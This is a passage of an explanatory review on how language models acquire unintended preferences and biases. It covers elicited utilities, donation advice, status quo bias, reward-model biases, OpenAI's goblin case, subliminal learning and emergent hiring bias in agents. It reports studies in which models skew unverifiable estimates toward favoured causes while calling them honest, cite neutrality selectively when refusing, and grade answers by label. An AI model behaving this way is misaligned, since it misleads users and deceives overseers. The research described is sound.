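where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If a model's answers were haphazard, no set of scores would predict its choices on new pairs. In fact, the predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x: such cycles made up less than 1% of the cases.

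To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b,

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If two countries share the same a, a difference in b of 2.3 times a means that ten lives in one are worth one life in the other, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, that was roughly the rate between the United States and Japan, with the American lives worth less. It also ranked lives in China above American ones, and lives in Pakistan above both. Asked directly, the same model may deny any such preference.

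These figures are a doubtful measure of how much the model values a life. The prompt describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. Suppose one option is that doctors saved ten people from cholera in Haiti, and the other is that they saved ten in Switzerland. The second implies an outbreak in Switzerland, where cholera is almost unknown, so someone who valued all lives equally could still prefer the first. An exchange rate may therefore partly reflect what an option implies about a country.

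The results also depend on which answers the question allows. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 of the same countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. In separate tests on five models, reversing the order of the answers to a survey question often shifted the replies by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models also set different compensation for an hour's delay in different countries, and that some models were much more sensitive than others to the question's wording.

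The forced choices may still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. A model with no preference should pick each country about half the time once the order is balanced, and GPT-4o did not. It may have a slight preference that shows only when it has to choose, or it may have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to a question about the value of lives. The ranking matters to users only if it affects something besides answers to questionnaires.

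### Whether the preferences change behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues made a first attempt to find out by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these were still questions about preferences.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a broader test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed leading models choose between every possible pair of 72 entities that could receive donations. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Elo formula used for chess players. In separate conversations, they checked whether the ranking predicted what the models did for a user.

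The models' preferences strongly predicted their advice. The correlation between the two was 0.94 to 0.98 when the user asked which of two entities to donate to, and at least 0.80 when the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. These correlations are less surprising than they may seem, because asking a model which entity it prefers is close to asking which one to give to. The prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to use its own preferences. Still, a user who asks for donation advice presumably wants more than the model's preferences, and would not know that the advice follows them.

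All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low. Three of them cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities. In refusals involving the most-preferred quarter, those three cited neutrality only 1% to 2% of the time and nearly always described the choice as a personal one for the user.

The results were different when the study measured the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to yes/no questions about short texts would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The gains were under one percentage point; one model's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that involved web searches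 or hacking exercises, but those tests covered only ten entities and could easily have missed a small effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for an effect on writing, where quality can vary more. They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to measure the preferences of seven recent models. According to their blog post *Do LLMs have desires*, the models ranked the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa above those of Western Europeans, and the lives of atheists and Muslims above those of Christians. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write for a competition in which the best entry would bring about a particular outcome. Each model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without knowing which was which.

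Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The method could detect better writing, since texts written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as biological weapons aimed at an ethnic group. Because that test used the same framing, its result partly answers the objection that the models recognized that the competition was invented.

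Zhou and Ackerman conclude that stated preferences of this kind are not evidence of goals that motivate a model. Their experiment supports this conclusion for writing quality, apart from effects of a few points. It does not test whether a model serves a Christian user worse than a Muslim one, because the outcomes were rewards and none described the user. Stated preferences can also mislead about what a model will choose. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), every model played economic games more profitably for itself than its questionnaire answers predicted.

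A model's preferences can more easily change an answer that the user cannot check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a certain threshold would send a donation to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. Other prompts reversed the rule. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one case where a low estimate helped, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and lowered its estimate to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million. It repeatedly called its estimates honest in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Models from the Chinese Qwen family often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

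Some other tests are closer to everyday use. Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its own developer, Google. In another test, coding agents graded a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of several. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled with a more capable model's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also favoured answers labelled as Claude's over those labelled as GPT-4o's. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

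Betley and colleagues warn that many of the effects are small, and that their tests cannot be used to rank companies because they developed most of the tests on Claude. An agent may reasonably expect better answers from a better model, but that does not excuse the bias in this case, because the agent could read the answers.

Together, the experiments suggest that a preference affects a model's behaviour mainly when the model can act on it just by choosing one answer over another. Naming a charity or skewing an estimate takes no extra work, whereas writing a better essay does. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If larger tests confirm this, the null results on writing may not extend to agents that handle money.

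The effect of biased advice also depends on how far people follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much to give to charity gave an average of £25.80 after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences are small enough to be chance. But the experiment measured how much people gave, and advice could have more influence on which charity they choose.

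### Advice that favours existing policies

A chatbot can also favour an option because it is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the chatbot advised keeping it.

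The team wrote 24 such scenarios and ran each with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The six chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. The reported odds of a favourable recommendation were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the reported figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

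Earlier work found similar tendencies. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), simulated people divided a transport budget and tended to choose whichever split the prompt presented as current, though GPT-4o did so less than other models. Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study in which four chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions to environmental problems. That is weaker evidence of bias, because incremental policies may sometimes be better. The Waterloo study avoids this problem by keeping the trade-off the same.

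Keeping an existing policy can be sensible, since repeal has costs and somebody once judged the policy worth having. But a gap of 36 percentage points seems too large for those reasons alone to explain, particularly as the prompts gave no details of such costs. The form of the question is another possible cause. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models favour inaction in moral dilemmas more than people do, and that their advice also depends on whether "yes" or "no" stands for a given action. A chatbot that tends to say "no" would reject both a new policy and the repeal of an old one, even if it had no preference for the status quo.

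The Waterloo team found status quo bias in only some of the advice it tested. Chatbots were about four times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. The chatbots' suggestions for recipes and home heating showed no clear bias toward the status quo.

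## How can training produce a preference that nobody specified?

As far as outsiders know, no developer asked for a chatbot that defends existing policies or refuses Chargers fans more often than other users. Training favours correct predictions and high-scoring answers, and models with very different habits can do equally well on both. Which habits a model acquires depends on accidental patterns in its data, quirks in the reward, other models whose output it learns from, and sometimes the random numbers that started its training.

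### Learning the wrong cue

A model learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training examples, including cues that will be useless later. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and the ink appears in the photograph. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a diagnostic model that relied heavily on such markings. The ink was good evidence in photographs taken after a doctor had judged the lesion, but it is no help when the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

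Any copy of that model would probably learn to use the ink, because the ink improves its score on test images from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cues that barely affect the test score. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

Suppose that every experienced applicant in an employer's records wrote formally and every inexperienced one wrote informally. Experience and formality are each 1 or 0, and the model computes

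score = a × experience + b × formality.

Suppose a model scores each applicant as a × experience + b × style, where experience is 1 for experienced applicants and 0 for the rest, and style is 1 for those who write formally and 0 for the rest. If the experienced applicants in past records all wrote formally and the others did not, any a and b that add up to 1 give every past applicant the correct score, which is 1 for the experienced and 0 for the rest. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 uses only experience, while one with a = 0 and b = 1 uses only style. A test on other applicants from the same records can't tell them apart, but an experienced applicant who writes informally would score 1 with the first model and 0 with the second. In real records the two traits would not match perfectly, but if only a few applicants break the pattern, a model that relies on style loses very little accuracy on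 the test.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. Between runs they changed only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting parameters. One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models answered between 96.0% and 96.5% of the standard test correctly. The researchers then used sentences about people in various occupations to measure how far each model relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

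Accuracy was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender stereotypes. The rank correlation was 0.08 on the pronoun task and 0.21 on the similarity task, so a developer could have picked a less biased copy with little or no loss of accuracy. But the developer would have had to know to test for gender.

The same thing happened with images. Fifty copies of an image classifier had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs (a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points), but their accuracy varied more on heavily pixelated ones (2.4 points). Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but the team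 checked four skin types and describes the result as exploratory.

An audit therefore applies only to the copy the auditor tested. If a vendor retrains its hiring model, the new version could have different biases even if the data, the method and the test score stay the same. The models in this experiment were small by current standards, and repeating it with the largest language models would be extremely expensive. But scale alone may not solve the problem, since a larger image model with much more training data still varied about eight times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones.

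### Reward models that favour surface features

The human choices used to train a reward model can correlate with features that have little to do with quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (excessive agreement with the user). They made 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions in each pair were rewrites, general side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel out. Three people judged which answer in each pair was better, and the majority decided.

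The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Reward models agreed with people most often about lists, so the high figure for lists mainly reflects a preference that people share.

The 39.4% should be interpreted with care, because two judges who both guessed would disagree half the time. The four reward models in the study disagreed with people on about 41% of the flattery pairs, but they picked the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. They differed from people on particular answers, with no sign of a stronger preference for flattery. The study also used three chatbots as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which showed a clear bias. They preferred the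 flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in the data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used lists, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to an even split. But by the usual formula for reward models, a 54.4% chance of being chosen corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher, so a slight preference among the people who compared answers can lead a chatbot trained on the scores to use jargon regularly.

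The controlled pairs fit this account. People's choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12 on average), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). People may have judged the features more harshly here than in the training data because each pair differed only in the feature, which made it easier to notice.

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model that developers built it from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". The underlying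 language models showed the same difference before developers turned them into reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 comparisons or more narrowed it further, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both even then. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on a finished product is uncertain. A preference between single words may have little influence on a long answer.

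### Automatic searches for reward-model biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. In 2026 several teams had language models propose the features instead. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to suggest possible biases and refine its suggestions over several rounds. The method found both known and new biases. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often preferred answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

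A language model can invent a plausible explanation for almost any choice, so these methods need a way to reject wrong guesses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of answers and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher. It keeps a reason only if editing the answers in both directions confirms that the feature affects the score, and only if people had preferred the other answer. The second condition filters out features that people like for good reasons, but also any bias they share. If the human judges preferred formal prose and the reward model learned this from them, the method would not flag it.

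*BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in language models that act as judges. It adds known biases to the test answers, asks the judge to explain its mistakes, and has a second model look for new biases in the explanations. Related tools look for biases in the preference data itself. One of them, *UNMASK* (2026), found length, formatting and apologetic refusals without a predefined list.

Years of research on length and flattery have not removed these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. The scores also depended on the order of answers and favoured the styles of particular language models. A reward model that favours one model's style could pass that preference on to other models trained with it. This might contribute to the shared preference for AI-written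 text in CVs and product descriptions, though nobody has tested this link.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A quirk in a reward can also spread beyond the setting developers designed the reward for. OpenAI described the best-documented example, a harmless one, in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

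The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, usually as metaphors. OpenAI investigated again and this time found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

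The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but the habit had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers containing either word. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and mentioning a goblin is an easy way to sound playful.

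The model also mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A model uses the same parameters in every conversation, so an adjustment that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

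Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. If some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more, and its new answers supply more such examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

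OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. The instruction became public when the company posted a Codex file on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the file twice instructed the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

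OpenAI's explanation is convincing because the Nerdy reward favoured the creature words, the words were most common where that reward applied, and they became more common elsewhere at the same time. The most direct test would have been to retrain the same model without the reward, but OpenAI did not report doing this. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. The fine-tuning data did contain the creature words, but OpenAI did not estimate how much of the increase came from that data.

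The process that produced the harmless preference for goblins could also produce a harmful one. A reward for a professional tone, for example, might give slightly higher scores to answers that treat formal writing as a sign of competence. Even if the developer applied that reward only to business tasks, the model could start to judge informal writing by pupils or patients more harshly. If the developer then used its judgments as training examples, the next model would learn the same preference, even if the original reward had been dropped. A model already in training when someone finds the cause may also be released with the bias.

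The goblin case differs in important ways from unequal treatment of people. A reader can spot a goblin in a single answer and find the others with a word search, whereas a lower mark for an informal letter looks like any other low mark. OpenAI still took months to find the cause of the goblins. The goblins also appeared in answers to all sorts of users, but unequal treatment requires the model to respond differently to different people. A reward can teach that only if the training examples vary in the relevant trait and the scores vary with it. The case shows that the effect of an accidental reward can spread, but not how often rewards contain an accidental preference about people.

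Laboratory experiments have produced more dramatic kinds of spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, meaning they also behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. Other models, fine-tuned on old names for birds, sometimes wrote as if they lived in an earlier century. CrowdStrike's conjecture about DeepSeek-R1's code relies on a similar spread, from political training to programming.

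### Traits inherited from another model

Many developers train models on the output of other models because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. A new model can pick up any bias visible in those examples, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done with goblins. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another even when the examples have no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning.

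In one experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" language model to love a particular animal, such as cats. They give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list. They discard replies that contain anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way.

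Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same parameters. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters until it generates similar numbers, and when the two models share a starting point, these adjustments can also make the student more like the teacher in other ways. In a different model, the same numbers have no such connection with cats. The numbers therefore don't contain a coded message that any reader could decipher, and a filter that searches for words about cats finds nothing.

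Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of parameters W, the new table is

W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B and A are two much smaller tables, α sets the strength of the change, and r, called the rank, sets their size. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but at rank 8 the addition has only 64,000.

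The LoRA rank made a large difference. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and only 10% at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the original parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

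The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. One student model was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in less than 1% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. Released models run with many different prompts, so a bias that depends this heavily on one of them would not spread reliably.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their results support this for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the effect there. The experiments also mostly concern favourite animals. A developer who trains a CV screener on another model's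 decisions has a simpler problem, because any preference for formal writing would be visible in those decisions, and the screener could learn it whatever its base model.

### What has been traced in released systems

The goblin habit is the clearest case of a developer tracing an unwanted preference in a widely used chatbot back to its training. OpenAI could trace it because it had the rewards, the training data and the users' conversations. Outside researchers have found biases in reward models that anyone can download, and have linked some of those biases to the comparison data. They can't trace how such a bias passes into ChatGPT or Claude without access to the companies' own reward models.

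The evidence for underspecification comes from models that researchers retrained to study it, including medical models designed for real use. Subliminal learning has so far been shown only in the laboratory, though some of the experiments used commercial models. Nobody has yet shown which of these mechanisms, if any, produced the preference for AI-written CVs or the extra refusals for Chargers fans.

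## Can new biases form while a system is in use?

A language model's parameters usually stay the same after release, so any bias it acquired in training stays too. But an agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, may keep a record of its earlier decisions and their results and read that record before each new decision. It can therefore learn while in use, and some of what it learns may be false. A bias that forms this way is emergent even in Friedman and Nissenbaum's older sense, because it doesn't exist until somebody uses the system.

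### How a chooser comes to avoid a group that is no worse

Suppose an employer hires from two groups, and workers from both succeed 90% of the time. The employer tries one worker from each group, then always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that exactly one of these two workers fails is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If that happens, the failed worker's group has a success rate of zero. The other group already has one success, so its rate can drop but never reach zero, and the employer never hires from the failed worker's group again.

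If both workers pass, the employer can still end up avoiding one group after a later run of unlucky hires. Only unfavourable errors last, because an employer who underrates a group stops hiring from it and gets no more evidence, whereas overrating a group leads to further hires that correct the error. Because 90% of the hires still succeed, the mistake does the employer no harm, and nothing in the results would prompt a second look.

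This employer is unusually stubborn, but more careful methods have the same problem. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated a chooser that used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing new options against proven ones. The chooser starts out treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each group. Its estimate for a group is then

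(successes + 1) / (trials + 2),

which is 0.5 before any trials, 0.67 after one success and 0.75 after two. In each round it draws a random value from its current beliefs about each group and picks the group with the highest draw. Groups with a short or poor record still get chances, but fewer of them as another group pulls ahead.

When four groups all succeeded 90% of the time, the simulated choosers still spent most of their 40 rounds on one group and rated it above the rest. They kept low estimates of the other groups because they had seldom tried them. When the groups' success rates did differ, the same method found the best group, as it is designed to do. Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people, who earned a cent for each success. The participants also formed false impressions of groups that did not differ.

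### The hiring game

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a hiring version of this game. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an invented city. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one vacancy from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). It is told immediately whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

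The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to whether people associate them with high or low competence and with high or low warmth. Doctors count as high in both, lawyers as competent but cold, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as low in both. Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in its own class of job, using entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p is the share of a group's hires in each class, the group's entropy is

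H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

It is 2 when the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one. The stratification index is the gap between an even spread and the actual one, averaged over the groups and then over repeated games:

index = average over games of (2 − average H of the groups).

An index of 0 means every group got an even mix of jobs, and 2 means each group was confined to a single class.

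| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten random jobs rarely divide evenly among the classes. A group with 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in another and 10% in a third would score 0.84, the human average. A group with 85% in one class and 15% in another would score 1.39.

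The index measures sorting by type of job, so it can miss outright exclusion. If a model hired Tufa applicants for every job, the Tufa would have an even mix of jobs, and their part of the index would be zero.

### Whether the models learned the bias during the game

Wu and colleagues compared each group's mix of jobs across 30 games per model, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix in every game. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that mostly got jobs as doctors in one game might mostly get jobs as janitors in the next. Early luck within each game explains this variation better than associations the models had before the game between the invented names and certain jobs. With such associations, the same group should get the same jobs every time.

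The researchers also asked models to fill single vacancies with no history, 400 times for each model and style of prompt. The index for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random choice would score only about 0.02 over 400 decisions, because luck evens out. Wu and colleagues instead compare the scores with 0.25, the random level for games of 40 rounds, and call them well below it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, so it probably started with some leaning. It was also the most consistent from game to game, at 0.30. For most of the other models, the initial leanings were small compared with the sorting that followed.

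In every model family tested, newer or larger models sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models with better scores on BBQ, the benchmark of known stereotypes, also tended to sort more. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results. The figures for Haiku fit this, since its index must have been about 0.2, no higher than random choice would produce. Haiku may have treated the groups evenly because past results had little effect on its choices.

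These models date from 2024 and 2025. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study but gives no separate scores for them.

### What reduced the sorting

Making the models' answers more random had little effect. Asking the models to reason before each answer usually helped a little, though often not by a statistically significant amount. Telling them to be fair, describing the city as one that values diversity, or listing equality and fairness among their values helped in some cases, but much of the sorting remained.

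Lower success rates made a larger difference. When only 10% of hires succeeded, most first trials failed, so no group built up an early lead and the models kept trying other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. Employers can't lower their applicants' success rates to reduce bias. Wu and colleagues also tested more realistic rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, with GPT-4o, the fairest model in the low-success test. Its index rose again, to 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

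The most effective change was a bonus for variety, worth

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job).

The first Tufa hired for a job like doctor earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. With this bonus, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash spread the groups more evenly than random choice does.

The bonus for a new group's first hire was worth as much as a successful hire, so rotating the groups was the winning strategy. The result shows that models follow a score more closely than a general appeal to fairness. When Wu and colleagues ran games in which each group really was suited to a different class of job, the bonus lowered the success rate. An employer would have to know whether the groups differed before deciding to use the bonus, but it is meant for cases where nobody knows.

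### From invented groups to real applicants

The sorting also occurred outside the hiring scenario. With no points to earn, the models still sorted refugees among regions of Canada (an average index of 1.13) and conscripts among military branches (1.26). The sorting persisted when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in ReAct, a common agent framework that alternates reasoning with actions.

When the applicants were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and the jobs included ones stereotypically linked to each group, GPT-4o and Gemini sorted applicants by group about as heavily as they had with invented groups, but each group got much the same jobs in every game. The measure of variation between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models mostly reproduced stereotypes they already had. The results for invented groups may be a better guide to traits for which a model has no established stereotype,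 such as a hobby or an unfamiliar school, since any label that the agent can see and remember could lead to a new bias, as the Tufa label did.

The applicants in the main game had no features except their group and the job they wanted, so the model had nothing else to learn from. In the refugee version Wu and colleagues added details about each person, and the index for ethnic sorting fell by these amounts on average:

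| Details added | Fall in index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details help more. This is true of education, but tattoo shape helped as much as age. The index covered only ethnic groups, so a model that stopped sorting people by ethnicity and began sorting them by education or tattoos would look less biased, even though it had only replaced one unfounded rule with another.

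Forty rounds is a short run for a hiring agent, which might correct early mistakes given more time. To test this, the researchers gave each group a different best job, with success rates from 75% to 90%, and afterwards asked the models which group was best at each job. GPT-4o and Gemini named the right group 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, while guessing would score 25%. The test was hard because there were 16 combinations of group and job class. A model that tried them all equally would have seen each only two or three times in 40 rounds, and would have been right about a third of the time, rising to about 39% after 80 rounds. The models made no use of the extra rounds, but this is weak evidence about an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

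The game also gives instant and complete feedback. A real employer may need months to learn whether a hire was any good, and a screening tool that starts a new conversation for each CV has no past results to misread. The risk is greater for an agent with lasting memory and quick feedback, such as one that decides which sales leads to call.

### Biases that appear only among several agents

Agents can also learn from each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 copies of one model play the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions arise. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

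In all four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents eventually all used the same letter. Over many games, some letters won much more often than others, although no letter is better than another, and the favourites differed between models. The researchers shuffled the list every time, so its order can't explain this.

In some cases the agents had a preference from the start. Given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A". With the list of ten letters, which left out "A", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

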